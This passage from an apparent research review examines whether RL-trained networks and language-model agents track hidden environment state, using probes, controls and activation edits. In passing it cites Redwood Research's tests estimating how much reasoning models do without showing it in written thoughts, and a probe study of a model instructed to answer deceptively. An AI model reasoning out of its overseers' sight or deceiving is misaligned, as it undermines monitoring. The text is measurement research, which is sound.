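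The pattern extended beyond Pong. For each of four agents, the new policies did worse than the originals in at least 22 of 26 Atari games, though only one copy of each agent was trained.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model can help an agent learn without being reliable on its own. During normal training, the model keeps learning from new games, so it only has to be accurate near what the current policy does. To test this, they froze the world model partway through training while the policy continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND then did worse, but another agent, Simulus, did not, so the model's continued learning explains only part of the gap.

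They also added an auxiliary loss that gave extra weight to the pixels around the ball. It raised the scores of new policies by 6 to 12 points for four of the five world models, though all remained far from 21.

### The hidden automaton as a text game

Allchin also tried his method on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024, as a feasibility check outside his main claims. In the text version, the symbols appear as messages from a tool. Arbitrary labels replace 0 and 1 so the model can't recognise a familiar counting problem, and the prompt does not reveal the rule. When the agent controls a step, it answers with a single token, and a linear probe reads the activations at that point.

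Allchin had the model answer without reasoning in writing first, because it could otherwise have written down the remainder after each symbol and read it later. A probe of the activations would then no longer show what the network itself had tracked.

He measured balanced accuracy, which averages the probe's accuracy over the states, so guessing scores 0.20 with five states. Before the 3-billion-parameter model had any training on the game, the probe scored 0.61 on divisibility by five after eight symbols. The model's activations presumably retained enough of the recent symbols for the probe to recover part of the answer, even though the model had not learned the rule. In episodes of 24 symbols, the probe scored close to chance.

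Allchin then trained the models on the correct states by adjusting a small set of added parameters. The table shows the probe's improvement over guessing, as a share of the maximum possible improvement, for the smallest and largest models.

| Divisor | Parameters | 8 symbols | 16 symbols | 24 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 billion | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 14 billion | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
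| 5 | 1.5 billion | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 14 billion | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 1.5 billion | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 14 billion | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Across all four model sizes, recovery on these counters fell from 0.48–0.62 with 8 symbols to 0.13–0.25 with 24. At 24 symbols, the largest model beat the smallest only on the last counter, by 0.04. It was also ahead at 16 symbols, but this may be chance because each figure comes from a single run.

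These figures are lower bounds on supervised capacity, because the models might have learned more with longer training or a different method. At 8 symbols, training seems to have added little. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.61 on divisibility by five, which corresponds to a recovery of 0.51, and training on the correct answers produced a recovery of 0.53.

### Six runs that nearly solved the task

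The reinforcement learning results were much like those in the small networks. PPO improved the language model on the software-workflow task, where a weaker learner had stalled, but made no progress on divisibility by five in three runs. The state was about as readable after PPO training as before.

Allchin next looked for a task in which a shortcut would earn clearly less than tracking the state. He chose divisibility by seven with eight symbols and 80% control. On this task, a policy can earn at most 0.71 of the optimum if it remembers one symbol, 0.76 if it remembers two and 0.96 if it remembers four.

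Even a policy with no memory can do fairly well. If the agent always plays 0, the remainder stays at 0 until the environment plays a 1, which happens on only a tenth of steps. The number is therefore divisible by seven about 44% of the time, which is about 0.56 of the best possible success rate of 79%.

Allchin trained the 3-billion-parameter model six times with PPO, using only the final reward. Every run spent some time on a plateau between 0.47 and 0.68, roughly what always playing 0 would earn. Five runs then reached the optimum, scoring between 0.95 and 1.05 (values above 1 reflect sampling noise), but four of them later collapsed to 0.13, below random play, and the other returned to the plateau. The sixth run never reached the optimum.

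The peaks were too brief and the measurements too noisy to show that the agents remembered more than the last four symbols, so Allchin probed copies of the model that he saved during three of the runs. The table shows a selection. "At the choice" means the activations from which the model picks its next symbol, and "end of log" means those at the end of the list of past symbols. Guessing would score between 0.14 and 0.20.

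| Saved model | Reward | Probe accuracy at the choice | Probe accuracy at end of log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Run A, at its peak | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Run A, collapsed 15 updates later | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Run B, at its peak | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Run B, 15 updates later | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Run C, collapsed | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Both collapsed models did worse than random play, although a probe could still decode much of the state. Allchin treats this as a planning gap. But an agent that always plays 1 would also earn about 0.06, so these agents may have been repeating one symbol. Their histories would then have been unusually predictable, which could have made the remainder easier to decode.

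Allchin found no case in which the agent earned high reward while the probe was at chance. A small recurrent network starts with random parameters and has to learn to carry the state, whereas the language model already carried much of it, and training did not completely erase this information. He concludes that a pretrained model's probe accuracy should be compared with its accuracy before reinforcement learning, not with chance. Otherwise an accuracy of 0.78 might look like something the agent had learned from reward, even though the model scored 0.87 before that training.

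Two of the successful models earned 0.87 and 0.86 of the optimum, about four times as much as the untrained model, but the state was much harder to read at the choice, where probe recovery was at most 0.40. By the cut-offs Allchin used for the small networks, they would count as having high reward without a readable state. This could happen because a policy that remembers only four symbols can earn up to 0.96.

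### Language agents that ignore what they observe

Other researchers have separated reward from state tracking in language-model agents without probing activations. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, studied ALFWorld, a set of text games about household tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. They wrote a script that searches places in a fixed order, based on where objects usually were in the training games. The script checks only whether the target object is present, then follows a standard sequence of actions. It solved all 134 test games.

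The script could get even that one fact without reading the description of the room. Agents in this benchmark usually receive a list of permitted actions at every step, and the list includes taking the bowl only if the bowl is there. Chen and Chen therefore removed or falsified each source of information separately. Their strongest agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning.

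| Agent's input | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Normal | 91.8% |
| Empty observations | 74.6% |
| False "take" actions added to the list | 83.6% |
| Both changes | 23.9% |

The agent needed to know where the object was, but could usually find out from either source. It paid much less attention to the results of its own actions. When an action silently failed, it repeated it in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of games in which 30% of such actions failed, because it usually noticed the problem later, when the next action was impossible. Since false lists and silent failures never occurred in training, some of the errors may reflect unfamiliar conditions rather than a general inability to use the information.

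Training can also make an agent rely less on what it learns during a task. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which an agent reads a short case description, questions a simulated patient and chooses a diagnosis or other medical answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on this task and then replaced all the patient's answers with "Unknown".

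| | Normal answers | All answers "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

The score without any useful answers rose by 25 points, more than the score with them. So much of the improvement must have come from something other than better questioning, such as better use of the initial description. Zou and colleagues also tracked how many new facts each question produced and how far the agent's stated probabilities moved towards the correct answer. As reward rose, the questions became no more informative and the agent updated its probabilities only slightly better.

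They argue that each weakness makes the other harder to fix. A good question earns no extra reward if the agent ignores the answer, and an agent that asks poor questions gets little practice at using answers. Informative questions were more closely linked to reward when a stronger method of updating beliefs processed the same questions and answers. A similar problem arises in parity, where the agent can't learn which final choice is right until it has learned to count.

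### Does learning to predict help a language agent act?

One remedy for agents that track their environment poorly is to train them to predict it. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether any benefit comes from the accuracy of the predictions. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. The first was rewarded for matching the true observation, the second for matching an unrelated one from elsewhere in the training data, and the third according to a coin toss. The table shows the results when the agents received the list of permitted actions.

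| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| Match the true next observation | 57% | 37% |
| Match an unrelated observation | 27% | 35% |
| Random reward | 53% | 30% |

Most of the gain in success did not depend on learning correct predictions. Even random rewards reduced the share of failed actions from 63% to about 20% and nearly eliminated repetitive loops. Training on true observations gave the best result when the agents had the list but the worst when they had to act without it, with 9% success compared with 15% for unrelated observations and 14% for random rewards. An experimenter who compared only the trained and untrained agents would have credited the whole improvement to a better world model.

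Better state knowledge does seem to help on some tasks. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes language models that learned to solve Rubik's cubes. Explicit training on how moves change the cube improved the models' representations of its state. After reinforcement learning, these models also solved more cubes than models without that training. The agent gets no list of useful moves, and each good move depends on the cube's exact arrangement, so a fixed routine is less likely to work.

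### How well do small models represent current ones?

The main results for these language agents come from Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current systems. Allchin's agents also had to answer without written reasoning. An agent that can write down the latest remainder only has to update it one symbol at a time, so his results for 24 symbols are weak evidence of what an agent could do with written reasoning. But Che and colleagues' agents reasoned in writing before they acted, and their knowledge of the state was still not closely linked to their success.

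Much stronger models have trouble with the same kind of task, though at far greater lengths. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models did well on aperiodic problems, which do not require counting in cycles. On harder classes, which include cyclic counters, their accuracy fell to chance when inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Model size was one of the main influences on accuracy among the pretrained models in that study, so the lack of improvement between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters in Allchin's trial may not hold more widely. The benchmark does not train models on reward, so it can't show whether reward would teach them the state.

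Tests without written reasoning also remain relevant to current models because they can help estimate the minimum amount of reasoning a model can do without showing it in its written thoughts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recommends that AI companies use them for this purpose. Its paper *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes such tests on 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. Counting can still be difficult without written reasoning. For example, according to one online report, GPT-5.5 could not reliably pick out the multiples of seven while counting down from a number below 100.

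Repeating Allchin's probes on the strongest models would require access to their activations, which developers rarely give to outsiders. Chen and Chen's tests require only controlling what the agent receives and recording what it does, so independent researchers could run similar tests on current commercial models.

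## How can these experiments mislead?

### Failure that looks like a shortcut

Agents that have learned almost nothing can still earn some reward, which can be mistaken for a shortcut. The first version of Allchin's abstract described weakly trained agents that earned reward while the state probe stayed at chance. According to the revised abstract, such agents only match random play, so there was no shortcut to explain.

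A normalised reward of 0.66, the agents' score on parity, is easy to mistake for partial success. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the same agents score about −0.03 on parity and 0.06 on divisibility by three. An earlier version of Allchin's paper also presented the barcode task as its clear example of high reward without the hidden state, but by the current figures those agents did no better than random play. The CoinRun experiments needed a similar baseline because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes.

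Rescaling also changes how many agents count as successful. With the same cut-off of 0.85, 26 of the 47 random machines with a readable state count as solved on the original scale, but only 13 do on the rescaled one. The number of perception gaps stays at 106 because that label depends only on the probe.

A low score can also mean that training was too short. A2C agents that had scored low on divisibility by three learned it when given five times as much training. The remedy is to train for longer and to report the amount of training with the conclusion. Allchin says only that A2C didn't learn parity with the amounts of training he tried.

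Results can also depend on when the network is probed. In his main experiments, Allchin fixes the length of training in advance and probes only the final network, so he can't pick a moment that suits his hypothesis. But probing only at the end can miss something the network represented earlier. In one of his language-model runs, the probe's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.46 within 15 updates.

### When the probe learns the task itself

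Experimenters train a probe on the correct answers, so some of its success may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from what the agent represents. Richens and colleagues point out that this can make it unclear whether a world model found with a probe is in the agent, the probe, or the two together.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes identified each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These random tags played no part in ELMo's training, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

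| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units could have memorised most of its answers. Making it smaller helped, but dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help.

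Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that word identities are easier to read there.

Low selectivity leaves open whether the network contains the information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, concludes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a network can't contain information about random labels. Its method, which prompts a language model to do the tagging, scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the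 opposite. A network that encodes each word's identity already supplies much of the information needed to predict the random tags, so the control task doesn't test the probe alone.

A probe for an automaton's state may succeed partly by using the position in the episode. Every episode begins in the same state, and a good agent steers towards an accepting state at the end, so position partly predicts the state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early positions work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. As a control, the experimenters shuffled the correct labels among activations from the same position, which left position as the only clue.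 All 50 main probes beat this control. The same shuffle would suit an automaton's states.

Allchin also measured selectivity, and found values of 0.26 to 0.59 for probes of a language model trained with PPO on divisibility by five, so the probes were doing more than memorising. But a pretrained model also needs to be compared with the version from before reinforcement learning.

### Information that the agent doesn't use

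Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether that information affects behaviour, experimenters have to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in a language model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

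Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Moving the activations along this probe's direction was already known to affect the model's answers, so even a probe that passes that test may rely partly on features the model hardly uses.

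Allchin's test changes the state that the activations indicate. Suppose an agent on the divisibility-by-five task has one symbol left and its activations indicate a remainder of 2, so it should play 1. The experimenter shifts the activations along the direction found by the probe until they indicate a remainder of 0. If the agent uses this information, it should now play 0. Random shifts of the same size show how often any disturbance would have the same effect.

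In some runs of the agents trained on "ends with 101", the state was easy to read but had almost no influence on the action. These agents had a probe gap of 0.65, which on a four-state machine means a recovery of at least 0.87. Yet the share of edits that changed the action as predicted ranged from 4% to 47%. In the agents that had also trained on predicting the state, that share was at least 32%, higher than after random edits.

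A weak response to the edits isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent can play this task perfectly by following the clock and ignoring the edits, as with "ends with 1000". An experimenter should check whether the best policy depends on the state before judging the agent.

An edit can also miss the neurons that the network relies on. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) simulated a recurrent network that stores the position of a switch, with 100 extra neurons that mirrored the switch but did not control it. A small push to the neurons that stored the position flipped the switch, and a decoder could read the change from both groups. Pushing the extra neurons changed only what a decoder read from them. An experimenter who edited only neurons like these extra ones could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information.

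An edit can change one behaviour without changing another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied a language model as it weighed several candidate answers in writing. The experimenters replaced its activations just before it mentioned one candidate with those from just before it mentioned another. The model mentioned the substituted candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The experiment was exploratory, and the experimenters had not set in advance how small an effect would count as none. Even so, someone who measured only the next mention could have wrongly concluded that the swap controlled the model's decision. Allchin's test also measures the agent's next action, so it doesn't show whether the agent would keep acting on the edited state for the rest of the episode.

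### Edits that create new behaviour

An edit may produce activations that the network would never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some state fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. An experimenter combines the horizontal coordinate of one natural activation, (1, 0), with the vertical coordinate of another, (0, 1). The resulting point, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

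Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common editing methods. They are harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. But they can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which might happen to produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted. Random edits of the same size don't fully protect against this, because they may never activate that pathway.

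One safeguard is to measure how unusual the edited activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edited activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals. Natural activations at the same positions varied about as much, with most ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. Grant and colleagues also tried a training penalty on edited activations that depart from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced these departures without making the edits less effective, though they don't consider it a complete solution.

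Richens and colleagues object more generally to editing an agent's representations to establish that it has a world model. The method requires the agent to adapt its behaviour sensibly to the edit, which they argue amounts to assuming that it behaves competently in the altered situation. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal world model. Assuming competence therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the argument "risks circular reasoning".

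The objection is weaker against Allchin's edits, because he measures how often the action changes and concludes only that the action is sensitive to the edited direction. It still limits what one can infer from the edits, because a table that listed the right action for each state would pass his test without containing any information about what happens next.

### When a probe finds nothing

A network may store the state in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) found this in GRUs trained to memorise and repeat a sequence of symbols. GRUs with 48 or 64 units distinguished the positions in the sequence by the size of the activations, so no position had its own direction. Those with 128 units or more gave each position its own directions, which suit a linear probe. Allchin's main experiments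 use a GRU with 128 units, which makes this problem less likely, but his tasks are different.

He therefore repeated the measurements on the random machines with a probe that had a hidden layer. Of the 106 perception gaps, 103 remained, and, as before, 86 of the 103 permutation automata had a gap. Because a flexible probe can partly learn the task itself, its success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's that the state is there, but its failure is stronger evidence that the state is missing.

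A flexible probe can be more or less sensitive than a linear one. In one of Allchin's saved language models, a probe with a hidden layer had an accuracy of 0.99 at the end of the symbol log, compared with 0.62 for a linear probe. In another, the flexible probe had an accuracy of 0.21, about the level of guessing, while the linear probe had 0.80. The flexible probe had probably fitted quirks of its training data, so it is safer to try both.

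The network may also hold some information about the state, but less than the cut-off requires. Vakalis calls such a result a "decode null" to distinguish it from a real absence of information. Allchin's cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, so he varied it from 0.3 to 0.7.

An agent that plays well visits some states rarely, which gives the probe few examples of them. Allchin's agents visited at least 93% of states on average, but not equally often, so he froze the networks and probed them on random play as well. The table shows the results with linear probes.

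| Recovery cut-off | Gaps, agent's own play | Permutation automata with a gap | Gaps, random play | Permutation automata with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86 | 75% | 96 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 99 | 82% | 104 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 106 | 83% | 112 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 112 | 86% | 120 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 116 | 87% | 125 | 96% |

Most permutation automata have a gap at every cut-off, but the earlier figure of 40% for the other 50 machines depends heavily on the cut-off Allchin chose. With data from the agent's own play, about 9 of those 50 have a gap at a cut-off of 0.3, and about 26 at 0.7.

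Random play mostly made the state harder to recover, although it was meant to reveal knowledge that the agents' own behaviour had concealed. At the usual cut-off, 102 of the 106 gaps remained and ten new ones appeared. On divisibility by five, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had made the state easier to read by keeping the machine in familiar situations. Their networks may also track the state less well in histories that they seldom met in training, which could explain some of the fall.

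Other checks changed the results little. With a flexible probe on random play there were 109 gaps, including 100 of the original 106. An earlier version of the paper, with only three agents on most machines, also reported 109 gaps. Splitting the probe's data by step instead of by episode in that version changed only 2 of the 153 labels. Allchin trained a different recurrent network, an LSTM, on the first 33 machines, and it had a gap on 22 of the 24 where the GRU had one. The LSTM test is the most independent of these checks, because most of the others measure the same trained agents again. None of the checks can correct for an unrepresentative choice of machines.

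### Which state is the true one?

Someone has to decide which states the probe looks for. Suppose the designer of the online form records whether the applicant saved page three on the first attempt or the second. If nothing later depends on this difference, an agent can ignore it without losing reward, but ignoring it would count as an error when the agent is probed for the designer's states.

Two states of an automaton are equivalent if every possible continuation either succeeds from both or fails from both. Of Allchin's 153 random machines, 10 contain equivalent states that the machine can reach. In another 23, the only equivalent states are ones the machine can never reach, which are harmless because they never appear in the probe's data.

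Even states that aren't equivalent may require the same behaviour. Allchin therefore merged all states that had the same value and the same best actions for every number of symbols remaining, which included all equivalent states. This reduced the number of states in 28 machines. He then tested the agents again on the merged states. No machine's label changed, so unnecessary distinctions of this kind did not cause the 106 gaps.

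The merged states may still include distinctions that an agent doesn't have to remember. In "Ends with 1000", for example, an agent with one symbol left can succeed only if the last three symbols were 100, so that state has a higher value than the others. The other states differ in value at other times, and the check keeps all five apart. But an agent that follows the clock doesn't need any of them. Allchin acknowledges that states may be interchangeable even if they fail his merging test, though states that pass it certainly are.

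A more direct test would calculate the most reward an agent can get without making a particular distinction. If that agent can do as well as one that knows the full state, failing to make the distinction is no reason to call it deficient. Allchin's finite-memory ceilings give this maximum for agents that remember only the last few symbols.

The designer may also describe the right information in the wrong terms. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a network trained on Othello moves. Nonlinear probes could read the board accurately when each square was labelled "black" or "white". When the labels were "mine" and "theirs", which depend on whose turn it is, a linear probe could also read much of the board. An experimenter who tried only linear probes and colour labels might have reported that the network hadn't learned the board. Trying several descriptions avoids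 this mistake, but the experimenter should test the best one on new data, because it may have fit well by luck.

### Changing more than one thing

Psychologists found that seemingly harmless changes to the two-step task could make habits look like planning. Attempts to fix a perception gap carry a similar risk, because a change meant to teach the agent the state may also alter the task.

For example, if Allchin had tested the partly revealing label only in agents that also learned to predict it, he might have credited the prediction task with the whole improvement, even though most of it came from seeing the label.

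The label also makes the task easier for an agent that can't count. If all five remainders are equally common, such an agent succeeds 20% of the time when it controls the last symbol. It can raise this to 22% by reacting to the latest label. Oracle-normalised reward can't reveal that the task has become easier to learn, because a perfect player already knows the remainder from the symbols and gains nothing from the label.

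The "hold" action is harder to interpret because it changes two things at once. It makes random symbols less disruptive, and it raises the task's control leverage from 0.43 to 0.52, so the agent has more to gain from knowing the state. Either change could explain why the agents learned more. An experimenter could separate them by letting the agent hold while the environment still chose only between 0 and 1.

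The cleanest comparisons remove one ingredient and leave everything else in place, as Vakalis did by shuffling the prediction targets.
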